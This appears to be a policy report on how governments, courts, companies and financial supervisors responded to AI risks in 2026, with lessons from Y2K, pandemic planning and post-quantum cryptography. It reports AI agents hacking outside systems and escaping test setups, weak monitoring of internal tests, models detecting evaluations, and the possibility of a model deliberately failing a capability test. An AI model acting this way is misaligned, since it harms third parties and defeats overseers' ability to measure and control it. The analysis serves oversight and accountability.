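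On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026). The public warning therefore came at least five weeks after the campaigns began. The FBI may have told likely targets sooner, as security agencies often do, but a small water company outside the networks that receive such early warnings would have had to wait for the public one.

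American officials agree with the NCSC about the remedy. At a conference covered by CyberScoop, Jason Bilnoski of the FBI said that the key was basic cyber hygiene, meaning routine precautions such as installing updates. Cairncross said that AI "hasn't created a new set of problems" but had exposed decades of neglect.

Defenders already know what to do, which should reassure people who expect institutions to adapt to AI. But if organisations have neglected basic security for decades despite the threat from ordinary criminals, they seem unlikely to all fix this in a few months.

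The NCSC's advice is right, but as attacks multiply, following it only as well as last year may not be enough. If an organisation faces 100 attacks a year and stops 95% of them, five succeed. If attacks increase eightfold and it still stops 95%, 40 succeed. It would have to stop about 99.4% to keep the number at five.

### Who is watching

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does much of the work of helping organisations in the United States defend themselves, and it entered this period with far fewer staff. Axios reported in June 2025 that about 1,000 employees, nearly a third of the workforce, had left since President Trump took office. Staff numbers are a crude measure of ability, and some of those jobs may have had little to do with AI. But the president's June 2026 order on hardening computer systems gave CISA's director new work, as Senator Budd notes in his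 letter, and the agency needs staff to do it.

AI companies have more money and expertise than CISA, but they find it hard to show that their own safeguards work. On 20 October METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against their makers' intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of the company's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

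This is worrying because safety that comes from a model's limitations disappears as the model improves. Two weeks later, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR see the unflattering examples. Otherwise, outsiders would have had only the public version, which made the monitoring look better than it was.

Companies' plans for more capable systems looked weak even before the incidents. Independent experts graded eight companies for the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 AI Safety Index. The best overall grade was a C+, and no company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI more capable than people. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, so it may have chosen demanding questions, but METR's findings about Anthropic, one of the highest-scoring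 companies, support the same conclusion.

### Adaptation or unreadiness

Optimists can point to how much the companies learned in a few months. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI's disclosure. A Meta model under development hacked an outside system after an independent testing company set up the test wrongly, according to the news report on the website of the Office of Representative Lieu (2026). Other developers can now check their contractors for the same mistake. OpenAI also gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, which METR called "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations. The damage was limited, and the companies fixed the faults. Aviation became safe in roughly the same way, as each accident led to changes that made the next one less likely.

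Unlike an airline in an aviation investigation, however, OpenAI helped decide what the investigators could examine. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, while Forlini gives a shorter period starting on 7 July. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The missed warning in May therefore fell outside their inquiry, and the public has only OpenAI's account of what happened to it.

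The disclosure of another incident went worse. In early September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki in May. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed this only after the story appeared. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but this does not fully address the accusation, which was about executives.

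The optimists are right that AI companies can repair a fault quickly once they know about it and the public is watching. The record on detection and disclosure is much worse. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack after the victim had announced it, and the public learned about the German wiki because employees talked to reporters. People can adapt by trial and error only if they hear about the errors, and in 2026 that depended too much on luck.

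## How regulators, courts and financial supervisors are coping

A legislature can require companies to report incidents that might otherwise go undisclosed, a court can make them pay for harm, and a bank supervisor can demand a plan by a fixed date. How well these bodies do this depends on their legal powers, knowledge of AI and speed, and few institutions had all three in 2026.

### Legislatures

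Three American states have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

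The penalties are small. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers and far less for the largest. A company that wanted to hide an embarrassing incident could easily afford the fine, so the law's effect depends mostly on companies' fear of bad publicity.

Reporting deadlines would also have done little about the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI admitted responsibility a day after it connected its agents to the attack, well within both states' limits. The damaging delay was in the eight weeks before that. Illinois's audits could help more, because an auditor can check, before anything goes wrong, whether a company monitors its internal tests.

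California's law may also miss some of the models it was meant to cover. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier.

The European Union's AI Act is stronger. It applies to developers outside the EU if people use their systems' output inside it, and a company that breaks the rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and the first draft had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. Those rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission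 gained the power to enforce them a year later. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

International rules take the longest to make. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that on 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for weapons that choose their own targets. Experts now have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

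| Measure | Start | Takes effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal model review | Order signed June 2026 | August 2026 | 2 months |
| California SB 53 | Bill introduced January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| New York RAISE Act | Bill introduced March 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| Illinois SB 315 | Governor signed July 2026 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | About 6 months from signing |
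| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Proposed April 2021 | August 2025 | 4 years 4 months |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses | Proposed April 2021 | December 2027, on the Commission's plan | 6 years 8 months |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | Talks began 2013 | Draft due 2028 | More than 13 years |

California took longer than it appears to have, because its legislature had already spent most of 2024 on the catastrophic-risk bill that the governor vetoed. Counting from that bill, the state took almost two years. The states still moved faster than Amodei's comparison to Treebeard suggests, by requiring less than the EU did.

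### The federal review of new models

The quickest measure in the table was the White House's Executive Order 14409, which sets up a two-step review of new models. First, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" by testing its hacking ability against a classified benchmark. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

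Breaking Defense (2026) points out that only the second step is voluntary, because a developer can't refuse the label. But the NSA can hardly test an unreleased model without its developer's help, so in practice it can impose the label mainly on models already on the market.

The review tests for hacking ability. The benchmark does not cover whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or pursues goals its makers did not intend. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, sees the order as continuing a shift away from AI safety, in the sense of giving systems human values, and towards protection from threats such as cyberattacks. The review would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the government's 30 days need not begin until a developer is preparing to release a model.

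The same briefing notes that major developers could decline to take part and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money. It created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, but the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested funds for it in the 2027 budget.

Officials finished the review framework around the order's 1 August deadline, which is impressive for a process involving the NSA, the Treasury and several other agencies. They kept it secret, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still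 asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

Some secrecy makes sense, because a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to fail them on purpose and avoid the label. But the government could publish the kinds of ability it looks for and a way to appeal without revealing any questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes a check by federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and technical staff and do not depend on AI companies for money. This would take extra time, but the centres could correct the government's mistakes while the tests stayed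 secret.

### Voluntary rules and compulsory orders

How voluntary the system is depends on what happens to a company that refuses. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in late June the White House publicly urged Meta to submit its models, as most of its rivals already did. Two days later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company saying it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required a permit without an existing law to support it or a new one from Congress. Informal pressure needs no such law, and a company that gives in to it has no order to challenge in court.

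The government does have one compulsory power, over exports, and the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) describes how it used that power against Claude Fable 5. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the model's safeguards. Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, reportedly with as little as 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended the model for everyone. Access returned after 19 days, once the company had privately agreed to coordinate with the government on future models and to report malicious activity.

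This shows that a government with an existing power can act on AI within days. Its decision is much harder to judge, because it published no criteria and no evidence of a specific threat. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed with Anthropic that other available models could do the same things. Officials may have had information that these leaders lacked, but people outside the government cannot tell whether they did.

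The Atlantic Council article recommends that any such order require a written finding of broad and continuing harm, reach the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours, and expire after 30 days unless the government has new evidence. This order lasted only 19 days, so the time limit would have changed little. The written finding would have mattered more, because Anthropic could have answered it and Congress could have read it. A government with real evidence could produce a short document in a day or two, so the requirement need not delay it much.

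### What lawsuits can do

Courts usually act after harm has occurred. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI, which also faces more than a dozen private suits, says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

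A court can make a company pay, change its product and hand over internal documents, which a regulator relying on voluntary cooperation may never see. Judges do not need to be experts on AI, because each side brings expert witnesses. But courts act slowly. The eight states sued almost four years after ChatGPT's launch, and a judgment could take years more. Mississippi sued the cigarette makers in 1994, and the industry settled with 46 states in 1998, some four decades after scientists had linked smoking to cancer.

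Proving the cause of a harm is often difficult. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 in every 100,000 people suffer a breakdown each year, and that heavy use of a chatbot raises this to 13. The chatbot caused 3 of the 13 cases, but nobody can tell which. Civil courts generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, and the chance that the chatbot caused any given case is only 23%. If all 13 people sued with only these statistics as evidence, they would all lose, and the company would pay nothing for the three breakdowns it caused.

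Chatbots leave better evidence than cigarettes did, because there is often a record of every conversation. A family that can show a jury what a chatbot wrote the night before a suicide has much stronger evidence than a statistic. The evidence is much weaker when AI does harm through many small influences, for instance if people gradually stop trusting genuine photographs. Nobody has lost enough from that to sue, and it wasn't caused by any one company.

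Attorneys general can fill part of this gap. If a misleading claim costs a million people $20 each, none of them will hire a lawyer to recover the money, but a state can sue for all of its residents at once. Consumer-protection laws also usually let the state act against a misleading claim without proving that the claim injured a particular person, which is probably why the complaints focus so much on how OpenAI described its product.

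Catastrophes are a different problem, because a company can pay no more than it owns and courts award damages only for harm that happened. A developer that took a 1% risk of disaster and was lucky owes nothing for taking it. The Hugging Face breach was similar. It revealed a serious failure but did little damage, and compensation for rebuilding some servers would not deter a company of OpenAI's size.

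Criminal law also has a gap. Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. This is useful against criminals, but the main federal hacking law punishes intentional access, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anyone.

Liability works best for harms that are frequent, traceable and small enough for the company to pay for. Courts also need a standard for judging whether a developer was careless, and the safety frameworks that three states will soon require developers to publish could help provide one. The state laws may therefore strengthen lawsuits even where their own fines are trivial.

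### Financial supervisors

Bank supervisors started 2026 with advantages that AI regulators lacked, including wide legal powers, permanent staff and long experience of asking banks how they would survive a disaster. British legislators thought the supervisors were using these advantages too slowly. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026), the committee opened an inquiry in February 2025, received 84 written submissions and published its findings on 20 January 2026. The committee criticised the authorities for taking a "wait and see" approach. Its chair, Meg Hillier, said she did "not feel confident that our financial system is prepared" for a major AI incident, according to Burges Salmon's *Hot off the press*.

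The Bank of England disagreed in a letter of 1 April. The inquiry's page, UK Parliament's *AI in financial services* (2025), lists the letter among the responses published that month. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank, described its years of work in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The Bank had issued principles in 2023 for managing the risks of banks' models, and it surveys firms' use of AI every two years. An industry group that it co-chairs had also written two scenarios of AI-assisted attacks for firms to rehearse.

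Much of the rest of her list consists of meetings, surveys and discussion papers. A supervisor needs these to learn how banks use AI before it can write sensible rules, but it could do all of them and still not have acted. The committee wanted AI-specific stress tests to show how banks would fare in an AI-driven market shock. Breeden agreed that such tests were valuable and described work to include AI in the Bank's existing exercises, but gave no date for a dedicated test.

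The committee's best evidence concerned outside suppliers. If many banks rely on the same cloud or AI company, its failure could stop all of them at once. British regulators finished the rules for overseeing such "critical third parties" in November 2024, but the rules apply only to companies that the Treasury has designated. When Breeden wrote, almost a year and a half later, the Treasury had designated none, so the rules did not yet cover any company. The delay was the Treasury's rather than the Bank's. The committee wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026.

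Breeden also wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system. That judgement concerned the banks' own use of AI, but the same month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, and possible attacks on banks became the more urgent danger. The Bank had at least been watching for this, since its Financial Policy Committee had a year earlier named the changing cyber threat as one of its four concerns about AI.

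Supervisors then moved quickly. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system, raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). It published a formal warning on 7 July. The Bank of England reported on the same threat that day, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System*.

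*Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (European Systemic Risk Board, 2026) mainly warns that banks may have too little time to repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. When researchers find a flaw, they usually give the software's maker 90 days to repair it before they publish. Writing a program to exploit a flaw used to take experts days or weeks, but a frontier model can do it in minutes or hours. AI also finds more flaws to repair. Banks test each repair before they install it, because a faulty one can bring down a payment system. If too many urgent repairs arrive together, a bank has to leave some flaws open or install repairs that it has not tested.

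Suppose a bank can test 20 urgent repairs a month but 60 arrive. It can leave the other 40 flaws open or install those repairs untested. If each untested repair has a 1% chance of causing an outage, the chance of at least one outage that month is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Hiring more testers reduces the problem, but this is much easier for large banks than for small ones, and the ESRB points out that the weakest institution may affect the stability of the rest.

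The ESRB expects AI to help defenders too, but only gradually over the next few years, with attackers ahead in the meantime. It can only issue warnings and recommendations, while the European Central Bank, which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, has more authority. The central bank asked them to assess the threat without delay and to produce a plan of concrete measures by 31 October, about half a year after Mythos was announced. No legislature acted nearly as fast. The central bank didn't need a new law, because its existing powers cover any serious threat to a bank's computers, whether or not AI is behind it. It is too early to know how many banks have carried out their plans.

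European supervisors also depend on decisions made outside the EU, where most leading AI developers are based. The ESRB wants European institutions to have timely access to new models so that they can test their defences. If the US government's unpublished framework does restrict sharing models with other governments, European banks could be among the last to learn how attackers could use those models against them.

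### The shortage of expertise

Supervisors and regulators need to understand AI to use their powers well, but governments have fallen behind companies in using it. In early 2025, American job advertisements from private employers were about four times as likely to involve AI as those from public employers.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses of AI reported by 41 federal agencies in 2025, five times as many as in 2023. Clearer reporting instructions explain some of the growth, but probably not all of it. Five large agencies account for more than half of the uses, while the 11 small agencies that reported any had only 60 between them. Of the projects whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60% were at the pilot stage or earlier.

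Staffing is the harder problem. Less than 3% of the technical jobs the government has advertised since 2016 mention AI skills. Such advertisements rose to 318 in 2024, after President Biden ordered a hiring drive. Between the start of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Many people hired in the drive were still on probation when the Trump administration cut the workforce in early 2025, which made them the easiest to dismiss. Brookings could not establish how many left.

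The June order tries to reverse some of this by expanding a scheme that brings in cybersecurity specialists. The scheme is part of the US Tech Force, which offers two-year posts. That is long enough to repair an agency's software, but a regulator also needs people who remember what a company promised three years ago. According to the Atlantic Council article, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, was short of money and had no confirmed director in July.

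Budget schedules make it hard for agencies to catch up. They start planning a year and a half before the financial year begins, so in about April 2025 they began work on the budget for the year starting in October 2026. That was a year before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos. A flexible fund for technology projects exists, but critics say it is hard to apply to.

Agencies also struggle to follow their own rules. They must record how they test and monitor any AI system that is the main basis for an important decision, such as whether someone receives a benefit. Brookings found that more than 85% of these systems in use lacked some of the required information. This does not prove that the systems are unsafe, and some agencies may have tested them without recording it. But it suggests that agencies should not rush to catch up with companies in adopting AI. An agency that avoids AI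 for years and then adopts it in an emergency will have even less time to test it.

Few governments have as many experts as the United States, even now, and most cannot test a frontier model. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives these governments a shared source of knowledge. Its brief on the Hugging Face breach appeared within months, which is quick by UN standards, and gave them an account from someone other than the company responsible. But the panel has no power to inspect companies or require them to change anything.

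## What earlier preparations achieved

Experts and legal powers reduce AI risk only if they lead to preparations that work. Governments have prepared for uncertain threats before, with mixed results. The year 2000 computer problem did little damage after an enormous repair effort. British pandemic plans were poorly suited to COVID-19. New encryption standards were published before anyone had built a quantum computer able to break the encryption they were designed to replace.

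### The year 2000 problem

To save storage, programmers in the 1960s and 1970s often wrote years with two digits, so a computer could mistake 2000 for 1900. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes an early mistake from 1992, when an infant class in Winona, in the United States, invited 104-year-old Mary Bandar to join because she was born in "88". The greater fear was that power, banking and air traffic control systems would all fail as 2000 began.

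*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts American spending on the problem at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. Worldwide estimates range from $300 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas warns that the evidence for them is poor.

When the date came, little went wrong. Thomas lists reports of 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns and of a $91,250 bill for a customer who had apparently rented a video for 100 years. A faulty repair cut off the Pentagon's satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. In the most serious British failure, a computer system at nine hospitals got women's dates of birth wrong, and more than 150 pregnant women received incorrect results from tests for the risk of Down's syndrome.

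The New Year would have been quiet if the repairs had worked, but also if there had been little to repair. Suppose a country had 50 serious failures. Without the repairs, it would have had 1,000 if they prevented 95% of failures, but the same 50 if they prevented none. Successful prevention always has this problem, because the disaster that would show its value doesn't happen.

One way to test what Y2K preparations achieved is to look at places that did less. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) points out that Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999 and that the country repaired only critical systems, yet it had no serious trouble. Unprepared small businesses and schools also had few problems. Quiggin concludes that most of the spending was wasted and that, outside a few critical systems, organisations should have waited and repaired whatever broke, an approach he calls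 "fix on failure".

He also thinks they could have known this by mid-1999. Many organisations had started their 2000 financial year by then, and one consultancy had expected 35% of all failures to come during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. But no critical system had failed, so that ratio implied that none would fail in 2000 either.

Italy did less than the United States, but in 1999 it still spent about $97 per telephone line (a rough substitute for the number of computers), compared with $195 in the United States and $38 in Venezuela. Late starters also got more for their money. Thomas reports that repairing a line of business software cost $1 to $2 in 1996, and that automatic tools eventually cut this to a few pennies. Quiggin replies that Australia could have waited for others' work too. That is true, but not every country could have waited, because somebody had to pay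 to develop the tools.

All three accounts come from people with a stake in the answer. Thomas had led Deloitte's international consulting on the problem, the committee was judging spending it had encouraged, and Quiggin had been a public sceptic in 1999. No government carried out a serious evaluation afterwards, as Quiggin and Slate both complain.

Tests run before 2000 are better evidence, because engineers saw the failures before preventing them. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set a reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and the computers shut the reactor down. When Chrysler moved the clocks forward at a car factory in 1997, the security system did not let anyone in or out.

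Tests also showed that such faults were rare. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found date problems in about three. In late 1999, new test results lowered the predicted failure rate for embedded chips, the small processors inside machines, from 2–3% to 0.001%. For the world's 7 billion or so embedded systems, that reduced the number of predicted failures from at least 140 million to 70,000.

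The repairs to reactors and other critical systems were therefore probably worthwhile, while much of the remaining work probably was not. But waiting to fix systems until they fail works only if somebody notices the failure. The faulty Down's syndrome test results looked normal, and nobody caught the errors until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

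Quiggin attributes the overspending to officials' lopsided incentives. Someone who recommended waiting would gain little by being right and could be blamed or sued if a system failed, while someone who recommended repairing everything could credit the repairs if nothing happened. AI companies often have the opposite incentive, because other people would bear most of the harm.

The forum post *Y2K* presents the response to the year 2000 bug as a successful model for AI alignment. The bug does resemble AI risk in that many organisations may depend on the same faulty software and fail together. But in the 1990s people knew what the fault was and when it would matter, and engineers knew how to fix it. Programs with two-digit years also behaved the same way in tests as in real use, whereas AI models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

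### Pandemic plans and COVID-19

Pandemic planners did not know when a pandemic would come or which disease would cause it. In Britain, influenza was at the top of the government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out that the preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

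This detail matters because the simplest way to slow an epidemic is to keep sick people at home. Suppose each infected person infects three others, and 40% of infections come from people who feel well. Even if everyone with symptoms stayed at home as soon as their symptoms began, each case would lead to 1.2 more (3 × 0.4), and the epidemic would keep growing. If only 20% of infections came from people who feel well, each case would lead to 0.6 more, and the epidemic would shrink. These figures are invented, but they show how one wrong assumption can make a plan fail even when it prepares for the right kind of disaster.

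Mengesha and colleagues write that this made the British response ineffective, but that claim is too sweeping. Protective clothing and spare hospital beds are useful against either disease, though flu drugs are useful only against flu.

A broader test is whether better-prepared countries lost fewer people to Covid-19. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored countries on prevention, detection, response, health systems, compliance with international norms and vulnerability to biological threats. The United States ranked first and Britain second, and both then had very many deaths. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published studies found that the index failed its first real test.

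*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found a correlation of 0.31 between countries' scores and their COVID-19 deaths per million people in the first half of 2020. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a good index should have produced a clearly negative one. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a worse early correlation of 0.52 for major EU countries and Britain. That correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates.

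Timing may explain part of this reversal, since the virus reached some busy, well-connected countries early. Another part is that prepared countries record more of their deaths. For example, a prepared country that records 90% of its 1,000 deaths reports 900, while an unprepared country of the same size that records half of its 1,500 deaths reports 750 and appears to have done better.

Age distorts the comparison too, because rich countries tend to have both high scores and older populations. *Over- and under-estimation of COVID-19 deaths* found a correlation of 0.62 between a country's reported COVID-19 death rate and the share of its people over 65.

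A later analysis, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, corrected for both problems. The table gives the difference in death rates, 300 days after a country's first reported case, for each 10% increase in the index. The estimates adjust for countries' incomes.

| Measure of deaths | Difference in death rate | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
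| Reported deaths | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
| Corrected for under-reporting | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
| Corrected for under-reporting and age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no difference |

The fully corrected estimate is only borderline statistically significant. The difference was clearer after 100 days, at 16%. Of the kinds of preparation the study compared, the ability to detect outbreaks was most strongly linked to lower death rates.

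Even with corrected data, however, preparedness scores do not always predict outcomes. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries and, after adjusting for age and other factors, found no meaningful link between these scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and one another more.

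The studies suggest that preparation helped somewhat, especially early on, but much less than the index's designers must have hoped. The index measured what a country was able to do, but a government can ignore even excellent laboratories.

The counting problem applies to AI too. A company that monitors all its tests will report more escapes than one that monitors none, so ranking companies by reported incidents could put the most careful developer at a disadvantage. As in a pandemic, harm from AI can cross borders quickly, and nobody knows exactly what form it will take. Planners for AI have less history to guide them, because no AI catastrophe has occurred, whereas pandemic planners could look back on several influenza pandemics in the previous century. However, a developer can examine a model and hold it back before it spreads, which nobody can do with a natural virus.

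### Replacing encryption before it fails

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems, such as finding the factors of a very large number, that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. A large enough quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster, could solve some of them. Nobody has built one, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began selecting replacement encryption methods in 2016 and published the first standards for "post-quantum" cryptography in 2024.

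Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, which is a good reason to start replacing encryption early. If files must stay secret for 10 years and replacing the encryption takes eight, the work has to begin 18 years before the first quantum computer that can break the old encryption.

Researchers can attack a proposed method for years before anyone relies on it, and in 2026 they began using AI to do so. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate method for digital signatures. The newsletter qtonicquantum reports that HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review and was withdrawn 17 hours after the attack was made public. Its designers had known about the attack since June. No working system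 depended on HAWK, so dropping it did little harm.

On 30 November Anthropic published a more worrying result, a new quantum attack on structured lattices. These are the regular, high-dimensional grids that underlie two of NIST's standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, which in the simplest case means roughly n raised to the power log n, where n measures the size of each part of the grid.

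If an attack takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the work from 2²⁵⁶ steps to 2⁵¹². If it takes n raised to the power log₂ n steps, the same doubling raises the work only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. Enlarging the grid therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

These figures leave out the attack's other costs, which are enormous. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimated that even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are still far beyond practical reach. On 3 December NIST (2026) also said that it remained confident in its standards. (Its statement refers to AI as "SI", in line with the president's renaming order.)

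The review group published its assessment on the same day as Anthropic's results, but Anthropic had given the results to several members two weeks earlier, on 16 November. That is still quick. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes the group as a newly formed panel of 21 experts. However, its members already had a public standard to examine and a common measure of security, the number of operations an attack needs.

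They expected the attack to improve and did not declare the standards secure. They advised organisations to combine methods that rely on different mathematics, and urged NIST to standardise more varied designs, even if these were less efficient.

That same week, the work on post-quantum standards proved useful against a different danger. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption already in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in this encryption that the post-quantum standards do not share. Although NIST had been mainly concerned about quantum computers, it had prepared a replacement for encryption that AI would weaken. This was partly luck, since the serious weakness could have been in the new standards.

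A standard also protects nobody until organisations implement it. Matishak and Martin report that a June 2026 presidential order set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important government systems and 2035 for the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended. NIST is urging everyone to speed up, but one official told CyberScoop that progress so far had come "in spite of" recent staff losses.

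### What made preparation useful

Preparation was easier to get right when engineers could describe the failure exactly. A program either handles the year 2000 correctly or it does not, and cryptographers agree on what it means to break a code. Some dangers from AI are almost as definite. A company can specify that an agent must not leave its test network, then check whether it can. It is much harder to specify the point at which officials rely on AI advice so heavily that they no longer make the decisions themselves.

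It also helped to make someone clearly responsible for the work. In the United States, a presidential council coordinated work on the year 2000 problem through more than 20 working groups, each covering part of the economy. The Senate committee wrote hundreds of letters to companies and public bodies, and thought that moving responsibility from technical staff to top management had been crucial. The committee was praising its own work, but Thomas similarly found that boards paid attention once auditors demanded evidence of repairs.

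By December 2026, it was less clear who was responsible for the encryption problem. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, published one short statement that named no weakened algorithm. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. He fears that panic will cause a rushed upgrade like the one before 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. Officials may have had good reason to keep the details from attackers, but they could still have agreed on who would speak for the government. Responsibility for AI is even more scattered, with the NSA, the Treasury, CISA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation each holding part of it.

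Rehearsals exposed faults while there was still time to fix them. The American information centre for the date change had problems with its reporting system during an exercise in December 1999, but the system worked well enough a few weeks later. The US Navy rehearsed the change with a battle group at sea. AI companies can run similar drills, such as testing whether the staff on duty on a Sunday night can stop every agent. But a drill covers only what its designers have imagined, and an AI agent may do something that nobody rehearsed for.

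Preparations also held up better when they did not depend on one scenario. Mengesha and colleagues, who build a planning method on this lesson, note that 12 of the 15 national scenarios used by American emergency planners involved terrorism, which skewed the list of abilities the planners thought they needed. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) describes the opposite approach. An organisation with crypto agility can replace an encryption method while systems keep running, so it does not have to guess which method will fail.

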